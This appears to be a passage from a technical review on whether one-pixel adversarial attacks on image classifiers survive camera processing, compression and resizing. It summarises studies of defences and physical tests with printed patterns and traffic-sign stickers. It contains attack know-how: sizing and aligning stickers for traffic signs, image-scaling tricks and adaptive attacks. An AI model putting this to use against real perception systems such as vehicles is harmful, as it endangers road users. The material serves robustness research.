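Camera makers expect some pixels to fail. *Examining Joint Demosaicing and Denoising for Single-, Quad-, and Nona-Bayer Patterns* (2025) reports that dead pixels can make up as much as 1% of a sensor, and that processors typically replace each one with a weighted average of nearby pixels of the same colour. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places this repair before demosaicing, which stops a bad value from spreading.

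A factory list does not include sites that fail later, so some processors also look for outliers while the camera is in use. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods common in commercial chips. One flags a site that has the highest or lowest value in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and replaces its value by median filtering. The other flags values that are too far above or below their neighbours and replaces them with an average.

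Both methods would normally flag a site that reads 200 when its eight neighbours of the same colour read 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 62 and 63. The median of the neighbours is 60.5, so the first method removes almost all of the deviation. The result is the same whether the value came from a broken site, an attacker or a real point of light.

This filter is much less likely to remove a sticker one network pixel wide. In the 1,080-pixel example, the sticker covers about 23 sites, including several of each colour, so a bright site has bright neighbours and does not stand out. Sarkar and colleagues point out that none of the common methods can handle clusters of bad pixels. Their own detector, a neural network, can find clusters, but it becomes more reliable by combining several pictures in which the defects stay at the same sites, which a sticker moving across the frame would not do.

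Noise reduction is less predictable. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cuts a lone spot from 140 to about 22. Delbracio and colleagues explain that many modern filters instead average each pixel mainly with others of similar value. A lone bright pixel has few similar neighbours, so these filters may leave it almost unchanged.

Phones that merge several frames can also weaken a brief flash. If it appears in one frame of eight, plain averaging reduces 140 to 17.5. HDR+, a merging method Google has used in its phones, favours a reference frame wherever the others differ strongly from it. A flash in the reference frame could therefore weaken less than under plain averaging, while one in any other frame could vanish.

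### JPEG compression

JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block with 64 frequency coefficients, from the block's overall brightness to its finest detail. It divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result. Large steps save space but erase small coefficients, because any coefficient below half a step becomes zero.

A change to one pixel affects nearly all the coefficients a little. The transform preserves the sum of the squared values, so a change of 140 spreads over the 64 coefficients with a root-mean-square size of 140/8, or 17.5. The table shows the result for the grey spot in the fourth row and fourth column of a flat block, using the standard brightness steps at two quality settings.

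| | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation steps | 5 to 61 | 10 to 121 |
| Changed coefficients that survive rounding | 34 of 64 | 15 of 64 |
| Height of the spot afterwards | 141 | 65 |

At quality 75, the rounding errors happen to cancel at the dot, so it keeps its full contrast with the background, though faint ripples appear around it. At quality 50, it loses more than half of that contrast. The numbers would differ for other positions and backgrounds, but moderate compression does not always erase a strong grey dot.

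A one-pixel attack that depends on an unusual colour is much more fragile than one that depends on brightness. JPEG stores brightness separately from colour, and many encoders also halve the colour resolution in both directions. If only the red value of a pixel rises from 60 to 200, its brightness rises by just 42 steps. At quality 75, rounding reduces that increase to 9 steps and removes the colour difference, so the bright red dot becomes a barely visible grey one.

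Compression does little to a grey sticker that covers 23 pixels. If the sticker lies within one block, it changes the overall-brightness coefficient by about 396, while the quantisation step is only 16 even at quality 50. Researchers have also tested the effect of quantisation on real pictures by measuring how often compression defeats one-pixel attacks on image files.

### Shrinking the picture

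The final reduction to the network's input size can weaken a single pixel more than any other step except defect correction. Shrinking the image from 1,080 to 227 pixels in each direction combines an average of 22.6 source pixels into each network pixel. If the software averages them equally, the change of 140 shrinks to about 6 (140/22.6).

Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one source pixel for each network pixel, so the spot has a 1 in 22.6 chance (about 4%) of arriving at full strength and otherwise disappears.

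Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many source pixels the software reads. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the share of the picture that affects the result is at most σ²/β², where β is the reduction ratio and σ is the width of the window that the software reads around each sampling point. The next table uses the window widths they found in three widely used image libraries. Its percentages and changes apply to the reduction from 1,080 to 227, where β is 4.76.

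| Method | Window width | Share of pixels read, at most | Largest change in a network pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 4% | 140 |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 18% | 140 |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 71% | 140 |
| Area averaging, all three libraries | 4.76 | 100% | about 6 |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 9.5 | 100% | about 6 |

Pillow widens its window the more it shrinks an image, while the bilinear and bicubic methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow keep theirs fixed. These settings come from library versions that are several years old, but Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found the same difference, and found that PyTorch's own resizing function also uses a fixed window. Some of these functions can widen the window, but the option is off by default.

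The resizing implementation can determine which pixel survives. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a 6-by-6 test image that comes out entirely black after nearest-neighbour resizing in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour resizing whenever the reduction ratio is an odd whole number. At a ratio of 5, for instance, each sampling point falls exactly on a source pixel, so a bilinear filter copies that pixel without blending in its neighbours.

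Someone who can edit the full-size file can exploit this. An image-scaling attack changes only the pixels that the software will read, so that a picture of a cat, for example, turns into a dog when shrunk. In the 2020 study, Quiring and colleagues showed such pictures to 36 people. The participants missed most of the manipulations made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5, but always spotted those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attacker could use the same weakness to carry out a one-pixel attack by editing one of the large file's 1,166,400 pixels. With area averaging, the attacker would have to change the whole block of about 23 pixels. Both methods require exact control over individual pixels after capture, which a mark in the scene does not give.

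Resizing can also erase a change that people see clearly. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They added a mark to a mathematics diagram so that the mark's light and dark columns cancelled exactly when the software halved the picture. The model therefore received identical numbers for two diagrams with different correct answers. For bicubic resizing at this ratio, the smallest cancelling pattern changes four neighbouring columns in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1. A lone pixel does not cancel in this way, so the usual resizing steps weaken or skip it.

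### Lining up a sticker

A sticker that covers exactly one network pixel keeps its full effect after averaging, because every source pixel in the block changes by 140. But it is hard to line the sticker up with the network's pixel grid, which exists only inside the computer. If the sticker is off by half a network pixel both horizontally and vertically, it covers a quarter of each of four network pixels, and each changes by 35.

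For smaller shifts, the network pixel with the largest overlap receives (1 − a)(1 − b) of the change, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts in network pixels, each at most one half. If every alignment is equally likely, this share averages 56%, or 79 steps. The share is at least half in 61% of placements and at least nine-tenths in only about 2%.

A sticker twice as wide as the area seen by one network pixel always covers at least one pixel completely. It also changes several others, so it is a small patch rather than a one-pixel attack. A misaligned sticker may still work, because pixels next to a vulnerable one are often vulnerable too. The calculation gives the change that reaches the network but cannot predict the label the network will assign.

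Distance also matters, but how much depends on the software. Suppose the camera with a 3.45 µm pitch and a 6 mm lens records 1,080 by 1,080 pixels, and the software reduces the whole frame to 227 by 227. A sticker 2.7 cm wide then matches one network pixel at 10 m.

| Distance | Width of a network pixel on the sign | Effect of the sticker at its best alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.4 cm | Four pixels change by 140 |
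| 10 m | 2.7 cm | One pixel changes by 140 |
| 20 m | 5.5 cm | One pixel changes by 35 |
| 40 m | 10.9 cm | One pixel changes by 9 |

A moving car also changes the alignment. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car travels 46 cm between frames. If the sign stands 10 m ahead and 2 m to the side of the camera's line of sight, its image moves about 3.5 network pixels between frames, so the sticker would be at the chosen position for at most one frame.

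Many systems first find the sign, cut it out and resize only that part. The sticker then covers about one pixel of the network's input over a range of distances, until the camera can no longer resolve it. But its alignment with the pixel grid depends on the edges of the cut-out. On a 75 cm sign reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, moving the cut-out by 1.2 cm shifts the grid by about half a pixel.

### Noise between frames

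A one-pixel search usually optimises an edit for one fixed array of numbers, but a camera almost never produces the same array twice. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, while preparing an attack with a projector. With the projector off, they photographed an unchanged laboratory scene four times with each of three cameras, at 30-second intervals, and compared each picture with the previous one.

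| Camera | Pixels that differed (L0) | Overall difference (L2) | Largest single difference (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89.2–89.7% | 9,844–10,371 | 45–87 |
| iPhone 16 | 68.3–79.2% | 4,075–5,970 | 33–78 |
| YI dash camera | 71.4–71.9% | 9,439–10,340 | 88–125 |
| Average of all nine comparisons | 78.3% | 8,264 | 75 |

The percentages make the differences seem larger than they are, since a pixel counts as different even if it changes by one step. In a colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the average L2 size would correspond to a typical change of only about 3 steps per value. However, the last column shows that on the dash camera, at least one value changed by 88 to 125 steps without any attacker, not far below the 140 in the example. Some of these large differences may lie along edges, where a tiny vibration can swap a dark pixel for a bright one.

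Averaging during resizing reduces errors that are independent from pixel to pixel. In the reduction from 1,080 to 227, a typical change of 3 steps falls to about 0.7. Flicker or a shift in exposure affects many pixels together, so it does not average out.

An attack may succeed only narrowly if the search stops as soon as the wrong category scores highest. Noise that shifts pixel values across the picture by a few steps could then reverse the result, or occasionally strengthen it. The attack would tolerate more noise if the search continued until the network gave the wrong label a high score.

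### Which spots should reach the network?

These calculations suggest that a deviation at one sensor site should rarely reach the classifier at close to full strength. Outlier correction will normally remove it. If that step is absent or misses the deviation, demosaicing spreads it into a coloured blotch, and averaging over the network pixel then reduces it to at most about 25 steps for a red or blue site, or 12 for a green one. The main exception is nearest-neighbour resizing, which would copy the centre of a red blotch about 4% of the time and one of its weaker edges about 35% of the time.

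A sticker the size of one network pixel has a realistic chance of working in some frames. It is large enough to survive outlier correction and most of the compression, and at a typical alignment it would still change one network pixel by more than half of its original strength. The attacker also has to get the colour right. When Biton and colleagues compared three digital patches with photographs of the same patches printed on an industrial press, more than 99% of the pixels differed.

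The numbers are based on a flat background, a sharply focused picture, a spot that keeps its contrast under the lighting, and a single reduction from 1,080 to 227 pixels. A camera and a classifier may each resize the picture, and Shocher shows that halving a picture twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that some newer models accept pictures at their original resolution. A network pixel would then be a single pixel of the camera's picture, so averaging would no longer protect the model from a small spot, although the other camera stages would still alter the spot.

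Some sensors use a Quad-Bayer layout, which groups four neighbouring sites under each colour and so changes both the outlier test and the demosaicing pattern. Sharpening can also strengthen a spot that earlier steps have weakened. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide found that camera processing can destroy, amplify or introduce adversarial patterns, depending on the processor and lens. An attacker who knows the exact camera could account for these effects, but one who doesn't would need a sticker that works across many cameras.

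## Software tests: one-pixel images after compression, smoothing and resizing

Imitating one camera step in software is an easy way to check these calculations on real pictures. The tester takes one-pixel images that already fool a network, applies the step to the files and counts how many the network then labels correctly. This gives a destruction rate for that step alone. Researchers have run this test for smoothing, added noise and pixel repair. For JPEG compression, the useful measurements come from faint perturbations that cover the whole picture.

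### Smoothing and noise

Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023), in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, used the three network designs that Su and colleagues had attacked. They drew 1,000 pictures from the original CIFAR-10 test set and ran an untargeted attack on each, using differential evolution with 400 candidates and up to 100 generations. The search stopped early only if the correct category's probability fell below 5%, so it kept strengthening an edit after the label had changed.

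They trained each design separately on the ordinary training pictures, on augmented pictures (rotated, shifted, sheared, zoomed or mirrored), and on a set enlarged by half with noisy copies. Before classifying the attacked pictures again, they either applied a median filter, which replaced each pixel with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, or added Gaussian noise, which shifted every colour value at random with a standard deviation of about 13 steps out of 255.

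| Network and training | Correct before the attack | Fooled by one pixel | Restored by median filter | Restored by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, ordinary | 801 | 358 | 203 (57%) | 160 (45%) |
| AllConv, augmented | 841 | 304 | 221 (73%) | 85 (28%) |
| AllConv, noisy | 498 | 219 | 123 (56%) | 76 (35%) |
| Network in Network, ordinary | 854 | 382 | 242 (63%) | 133 (35%) |
| Network in Network, augmented | 830 | 346 | 255 (74%) | 66 (19%) |
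| Network in Network, noisy | 850 | 270 | 161 (60%) | 55 (20%) |
| VGG16, ordinary | 815 | 527 | 364 (69%) | 182 (35%) |
| VGG16, augmented | 825 | 484 | 353 (73%) | 116 (24%) |
| VGG16, noisy | 841 | 446 | 279 (63%) | 121 (27%) |

On the three ordinary networks, the median filter restored 64% of the labels and noise restored 37%. Across all nine networks, the filter restored 66%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is about half.

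The noise was roughly four times as strong as the typical change between frames that Biton and colleagues measured, yet most labels stayed wrong. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that noise does not remove the altered pixel. Some labels may have stayed wrong because the noise itself caused errors. This is less likely for the networks trained on noisy pictures, yet noise restored an even smaller share of their labels. Ordinary sensor noise therefore seems to do little to stop the attack when the altered pixel reaches the network at full strength.

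Training also affected how often the attack initially worked. One pixel fooled the ordinary VGG16 on 65% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 53% for the version trained on noisy pictures. For Network in Network, noisy training cut the rate from 45% to 32%. But AllConv, when trained the same way, labelled only 498 of the 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly. The team trained each version once, and gave the augmented networks 70 passes through the data instead of 100, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

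The attack fooled the ordinary networks on 51% of correctly labelled pictures, compared with the roughly 30% that Su and colleagues reached on the same test set. These designs were thus more vulnerable in the rerun than in the original experiment, perhaps because each team trained its own copies. Arvidsson and colleagues call their result slightly worse than the original 68%, but that comparison is less fair.

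### Why a third of the filtered pictures stayed wrong

Arvidsson and colleagues report that the median filter removed the visible trace of the altered pixel in every case. They suspect that the networks sometimes could not recognise the smoothed picture. A 3-pixel window is almost a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the filter also erases a good deal of real detail.

This explanation is supported by the fact that one altered pixel can move the median of a window only as far as the next value in rank. For example, if the nine values in a window are the whole numbers from 56 to 64, the median is 60, and changing any one of them to any value leaves the median between 59 and 61. The altered pixel falls in at most nine windows, so the filtered attack and the filtered original differ in at most nine pixels. The differences are usually small, except where the middle values are far apart,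 as they can be along an edge.

Many of the remaining errors would probably have occurred without any attack. Filtering the unaltered version of each picture would show whether the network gets it wrong too. Arvidsson and colleagues did not measure how their filters affected accuracy on unaltered pictures and left this for future work.

The same gap makes their summary measure, the defence ratio, too favourable. For the ordinary AllConv network, they add the 203 restored pictures to the 443 on which the attack had failed, for a total of 646 out of 801, or 81%. This assumes that the filter kept the correct label on all 443. They acknowledge that the defences sometimes spoiled a correct label on such pictures, but they did not count these cases. The same problem affects their best result, 83 successful attacks on 1,000 pictures against an AllConv network with augmented training and a median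 filter.

The AllConv network with augmented training scored 0.982 on a measure of classification quality, the area under the ROC curve, when tested on unaltered pictures with no smoothing. Morshed and colleagues mistakenly credit smoothing with raising the measure to that value.

The 64% is also hard to apply to cameras because the test filtered pictures at the network's input size, 32 by 32 pixels. A camera filters at the sensor's resolution, where a sticker as wide as one network pixel is too large for a small filter to remove. *David and Goliath*, a study of attacks on compact networks for small devices, likewise found that smoothing becomes less effective as more pixels are altered. Arvidsson and colleagues' result is a fair estimate for a product that adds a median filter just before its classifier, but only if the attacker does not know about the filter.

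### Repairing only the suspicious pixel

Some defences try to repair only the altered pixel. Arvidsson and colleagues describe one by Tso and colleagues that replaces any pixel too different from its neighbours, much as a camera corrects defective pixels. The reported protection rate was 90% to 92% against attacks on 1 to 15 pixels, and the network did not need retraining.

A patch-selection denoiser by Chen and colleagues did better still on CIFAR-10, with a defence rate of 98.6% against one-pixel attacks. A neural network trained on randomly speckled pictures produces a cleaned copy of the whole image. The program then compares the two images patch by patch and replaces only the patches of the original in which enough pixels differ strongly. Chen and colleagues report almost no side effects on clean pictures. Arvidsson and colleagues object that the method degrades the image because it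 replaces patches whether or not it has detected an attack.

In *Do not get fooled* (2021), Husnoo and Anwar approach the problem through robust principal component analysis. This method treats the picture as a table of numbers M and splits it into a structured part L and a part S that is zero almost everywhere. In its standard form, it has to

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The first term is small when a few repeating patterns can describe L. The second adds up the sizes of the isolated deviations, and λ sets how heavily they count. A pixel that fits no pattern tends to end up in S, so L serves as the repaired picture. Morshed and colleagues report a restored accuracy of 98.7% for this defence in tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with the small network LeNet, and found that a λ of 0.5 worked best. The figures they give for other papers are not always reliable, so this one deserves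 some caution.

The high rates suggest that selective repair avoids much of the damage a general median filter does, though the studies used different networks and pictures. The rates are also consistent with the earlier calculation that outlier correction would remove a deviation at a single sensor site.

### JPEG and faint patterns

*Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks Using JPEG Compression and One-Pixel Attack* (2023), by Cucu, Valenzise and colleagues, describes a defence that combines the two techniques. Morshed and colleagues list the method as JPEG plus a targeted one-pixel edit, tested on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, and report that compression at quality 20 reduced the attack success rate to 12.5%. That rate is for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly, so it does not show how many one-pixel images still fool a classifier after compression.

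An earlier paper, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), gives fuller results for the same kind of whole-image attack. The team cropped the ImageNet validation pictures to 221 by 221 pixels and attacked OverFeat, a network from 2013, with the fast gradient sign method. This method calculates whether raising or lowering each value in a picture would increase the network's error, then changes every value by the same amount in the direction that increases it. The team used changes of 1, 5 and 10 steps out of 255, then compressed the altered pictures at JPEG quality 75. OverFeat's accuracy on the original pictures was 58%.

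| Change to every value | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 steps | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 steps | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size as JPEG compression's would help. For the one-step attack, they took the changes that compression had made to each picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, lower than with the attack alone. The benefit must therefore depend on which details JPEG discards, though they did not know exactly why it worked on small perturbations.

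Rounding probably explains a large part of it. If every brightness value in an 8-by-8 block moves up or down by one step, the root-mean-square change in the block's 64 frequency coefficients is 1. At quality 75 the smallest quantisation step for brightness is 5, so on a flat block a coefficient has to change by at least 2.5 to survive rounding, and most of the one-step pattern disappears. A ten-step pattern produces a root-mean-square change of 10, and much more of it survives. Raising the grey pixel in the earlier example by 140 produces a change of 17.5. That is larger within its block than the change from the ten-step pattern, so moderate compression should affect it less.

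Median filtering has the opposite effect. On a flat grey area, a 3-by-3 median filter removes a lone spike of 140 steps but leaves unchanged a faint checkerboard whose pixels are alternately 5 steps too bright and 5 too dark. In any window on the checkerboard, the centre and four corners share one sign and outnumber the other four pixels, so the median equals the centre's value. Plain averaging over the same window weakens both patterns to a ninth, leaving the spike at about 16 steps and the checkerboard at less than 1.

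Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing defence uses this difference. It combines a median filter with a reduction in colour depth, which rounds each value to one of a few levels. With eight levels, the gaps are about 36 steps wide, so rounding erases many 5-step changes but keeps a 140-step one. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that reducing colour depth worked well against attacks with a small L2 or L∞ size but less well against L0 attacks, for which smoothing was effective. The destruction rate for a faint pattern therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate for one-pixel attacks, even when the processing is identical.

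Stronger compression would eventually stop a bright-pixel attack too, but *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that heavy compression also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, while light compression often leaves too much of the perturbation.

### Attackers who plan for the processing

All the destruction rates so far come from attackers who ignored the processing. An attacker who knows that the system will smooth or compress a picture can include that step in the search and keep only edits that still work afterwards. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it has defeated many defences that looked strong against attackers who did not account for them.

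He, Wei and colleagues (2017) showed this for feature squeezing in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Xu and colleagues had found that squeezing alone stopped 84% to 100% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. He and colleagues took 100 random test pictures each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, discarded those the classifier got wrong, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the network and the defence. They built the median filter into the network they were attacking. For colour-depth reduction, they checked each intermediate picture after rounding and restarted the search from several random points.

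On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks fooled the network on every picture. The average L2 size of the perturbation, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.205 with a 2-by-2 median filter, compared with 0.214 without a filter. Reducing the colours to eight levels per channel raised it to 0.945. Changing all three values of a single pixel by 140 steps has an L2 size of about 0.95. The attacks' changes were thus no larger overall than a typical one-pixel edit, but they could be spread over the whole picture.

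The same objection applies to JPEG. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes it as a viable defence only when the attacker leaves compression out of the attack. Rounding makes the attacker's calculation harder, because a small change to a pixel often leaves the compressed result unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which way to adjust the pixel. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, note that researchers have developed smooth approximations of JPEG to get around this.

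A one-pixel search would not need the approximation, because differential evolution uses only the network's output. The program could compress each of its 40,000 candidates before scoring it. This would be easy, but no one seems to have published a one-pixel attack optimised through JPEG compression or through the kind of resizing a camera system performs.

In the nearest test, which covers other defences, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran an evolutionary search against defended versions of ResNet on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, as reported in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*. Because the search scores each candidate on the defended network, it can adapt without information about how the defence works. One-pixel attacks succeeded on 12% of pictures with no defence, 17% with feature squeezing and 16% with total variance minimisation, which smooths out fine variation. The paper does not specify whether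 the feature squeezing used smoothing, colour reduction or both.

These results show no sign that either defence helped against one-pixel attacks, but they are too uncertain to show that the defences made things worse. With 100 pictures, a gap of five could easily be due to chance. The success rate against total variance minimisation even fell from 16% to 12% when Kotyan and Vargas allowed three pixels instead of one, although a three-pixel attacker can do everything a one-pixel attacker can. Changing the search method made more difference than adding a defence, as differential evolution fooled the undefended network on 24% of pictures. The best network they could train with the smoothing defence was also only 47.55% accurate, compared with 92.67% for the ordinary one.

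Adaptation should help a one-pixel attacker less than an attacker who can alter the whole picture. An attacker with the whole picture to work with, as in the tests by He and colleagues, could move the changes to wherever the filter would let them through, but a one-pixel attacker can adjust only a position and three colour values. No choice of colour can push the median in a 3-by-3 window past the next value in rank. In the earlier example of area averaging from 1,080 to 227 pixels, changing one source pixel by 255 steps changes any pixel in the smaller picture by at most 11 steps. JPEG gives the attacker more options, because they could choose a grey change over a coloured one and a position where rounding does little harm to it. Resizing methods that skip most pixels also give the attacker more options, if the attacker knows which pixels the software reads.

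An attacker can also edit the compressed data. Fan and colleagues (2024) did this in *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification*, using vector quantisation, which stores a picture as a list of references to a shared set of small image blocks. Replacing one reference swaps a whole block when the software rebuilds the picture. The attack fooled three networks on an average of 55.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 77.4% of pictures in Fashion MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. However, it alters more than one pixel of the rebuilt picture and requires access to the data after capture.

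### Effects missing from the files

These experiments start with a perfect one-pixel edit, which a camera would rarely produce, and then usually apply one operation at a time. In a real camera, several operations act in sequence. For instance, blur may spread a spot before the outlier filter runs, making the filter less likely to remove it.

The surrounding picture also stays fixed in an image file. When a camera moves, nearby objects shift against distant ones (parallax), so the background around a sign changes even if the sticker on it does not. Glare can turn a dark glossy dot white for a few frames. Printers cannot reproduce every colour an image file can specify, and the camera records the printed colour under whatever light falls on it.

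An outsider may also not know which filters a camera applies, in what order or how strongly. Cameras often adjust exposure and white balance to the scene automatically, so they can process the same sticker differently from one moment to the next. A simulation can include all these effects, but its designer has to guess their size, and checking the guesses requires photographing a printed target.

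## Photographs of small perturbations: printed images, one-pixel stickers and lens dots

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to print adversarial examples, photograph them and count how many still fooled a network. Their perturbations were faint patterns covering the whole picture. Physical evidence on one-pixel attacks is much scarcer. Morshed and colleagues' review of 32 studies describes only one physical test, a small experiment with traffic signs. The work on faint patterns is still useful because it measures how much of a digital attack survives printing and photography.

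### Faint patterns on paper

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full knowledge of the network. They generated the perturbations with three methods, and for each method they limited the change in any colour value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

- The fast method is the fast gradient sign method from Dziugaite and colleagues' JPEG experiment, which moves every value once, by the full limit.
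- The basic iterative method moves values one step at a time and recalculates the directions after each move. With a limit of 16, it makes 20 moves.
- The least-likely-class method also makes small moves, but towards the label that the network considers least probable for the picture. A dog might become an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog.

For each method and limit, the team printed clean and altered versions of 102 pictures on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets in normal indoor light with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, pointed roughly straight at the page. Software used the QR codes to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures at their original size. The team discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all four codes, typically losing 3% to 6% of the pictures.

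One run of the experiment used random pictures, and the other used pictures chosen to favour the attacker. In the chosen set, the network labelled every clean file correctly and every altered file wrongly, with at least 80% confidence.

The destruction rate has a simple formula. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the network gives picture X its true label y, and 0 if it does not. If X is the clean picture, X′ the altered one and T(X′) the photograph of the altered one, then

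d = Σ C(X, y) · [1 − C(X′, y)] · C(T(X′), y) / Σ C(X, y) · [1 − C(X′, y)],

with both sums running over all the pictures. The denominator counts the examples that worked as files, and the numerator counts those that photography undid.

| Limit per value | Fast, random pictures | Fast, chosen pictures | Basic iterative, random | Basic iterative, chosen | Least-likely class, random | Least-likely class, chosen |
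|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 steps | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 steps | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 steps | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Each percentage comes from at most 102 pictures, and the percentages for random pictures count only those on which the attack had already fooled the classifier. Differences of a few points could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the fast and least-likely-class methods is too large and consistent to be.

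### Why the crudest method survived best

The least-likely-class method was the strongest attack on image files but the weakest after the images were printed and photographed. With a limit of 16 steps and random pictures, the network classified 1.0% of the files altered by this method correctly, compared with 36.3% for the fast method. For the photographs, the figures were 60.0% for the least-likely-class method and 36.4% for the fast method.

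Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. The fast method changes every value by as much as the limit allows, while the iterative methods often make smaller changes to many values in combination. If an attack depends on one pixel being three steps brighter than its neighbour, slight blur or noise can remove the difference. A coarser pattern with larger changes can tolerate more of both.

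The chosen pictures support this explanation, since requiring high confidence raised the destruction rate at all four limits for both iterative methods. The high scores apparently depended on finely tuned combinations of pixel values that did not survive printing and photography. A wrong label given with 95% confidence on the digital file can therefore be less likely to survive being photographed than one given with 60%. A one-pixel search has less room for such fine-tuning because it adjusts only five numbers, but it can still fine-tune the pixel's exact position.

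The team also applied distortions separately to 1,000 pictures in software to find out which parts of the process destroyed adversarial examples. At a limit of 16 steps, changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples, but no distortion destroyed all of them.

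### What the destruction rate leaves out

Photography alone causes some errors, so a low destruction rate does not always mean that the perturbation survived. In the chosen set for the fast method at 16 steps, the network had labelled every clean file correctly, but it mislabelled 18.2% of the photographs of those clean pictures. It mislabelled 94.9% of the photographs of the altered ones, so the attack still had a large effect.

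At the other extreme, with the least-likely-class method at 2 steps, the network mislabelled 7.8% of the clean photographs and 6.9% of the altered ones. This comparison suggests that none of the attacks survived, although the destruction rate of 93.1%, taken alone, suggests that about 7% did.

The measure also depends on what counts as success. With the fast method at 16 steps and random pictures, the network's first label was wrong for about two-thirds of the altered photographs, but the correct label was missing from its top five for only about a third. An attack could therefore defeat a system that acts on a single label but fail against one that shows a person several possibilities.

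These results are hard to transfer to one-pixel attacks. A change of 16 steps to each of Inception's 268,203 input values has an L2 size of about 8,300 steps. Changing all three values of one pixel by 140 steps gives about 240, roughly one thirty-fourth as much. The camera can ruin a large part of the faint pattern and still leave enough to change the label, but if it ruins the one altered pixel, it removes the entire one-pixel perturbation.

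The experiment was also easier for the attacker than a real scene would be. The camera captured a flat printed picture of a washing machine, and the attacker could alter any part of that picture. On a real washing machine, the attacker could alter only the surface. However, the prints also fooled a system the team had not designed them for. When the team pointed a phone running a TensorFlow demonstration app at several prints, the app, which used a different model, switched from the correct label to a wrong one.

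### The objection from distance and angle

In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth (2017) challenged the relevance of such results to driving, because a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. When they varied both, most of the perturbations failed. They suggested that a perturbation works only at certain scales, which would limit a car's errors to a short stretch of road.

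The two teams studied different tasks. Kurakin and colleagues photographed each page from roughly straight ahead, and their software used the QR codes, which road signs lack, to correct most of the remaining differences in size and angle. Lu and colleagues also considered object detection, in which software must find a sign in a wider view and identify it. A perturbation can therefore survive printing and photography, as in the 2016 experiment, and still be of little use against a moving car.

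A fine pattern fades with distance because each camera pixel averages over more of the print. Suppose a camera one metre from a print records each printed pixel separately. From two metres, each camera pixel covers four printed pixels, and from four metres it covers 16. If the pattern raises or lowers each pixel value by 16 steps roughly at random, averaging shrinks it to about 8 steps at two metres and 4 at four metres. Real perturbations contain some larger shapes and would fade more slowly. The picture itself consists mostly of larger shapes, so the network can still recognise it after the pattern has faded.

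Other researchers soon built larger physical attacks that tolerate changes in distance and angle. The objection still applies to perturbations optimised for one fixed picture, including those from the standard one-pixel search. Camera movement changes how large a one-pixel sticker appears in the network's input image and how it lines up with the pixels there, although a solid sticker does not cancel itself out as a fine pattern does.

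### A one-pixel attack on real traffic signs

Huang, Jiang and Xia (2023) tested the idea directly in *Deceiving Traffic Sign Recognition with Physical One-Pixel Attacks*. The paper comes from IRC-SET 2022, a Singapore conference for young researchers that also accepts work from secondary schools. They trained their network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 sign pictures. According to Morshed and colleagues, the network was TrafficSignNet and the pictures were 32 by 32 pixels.

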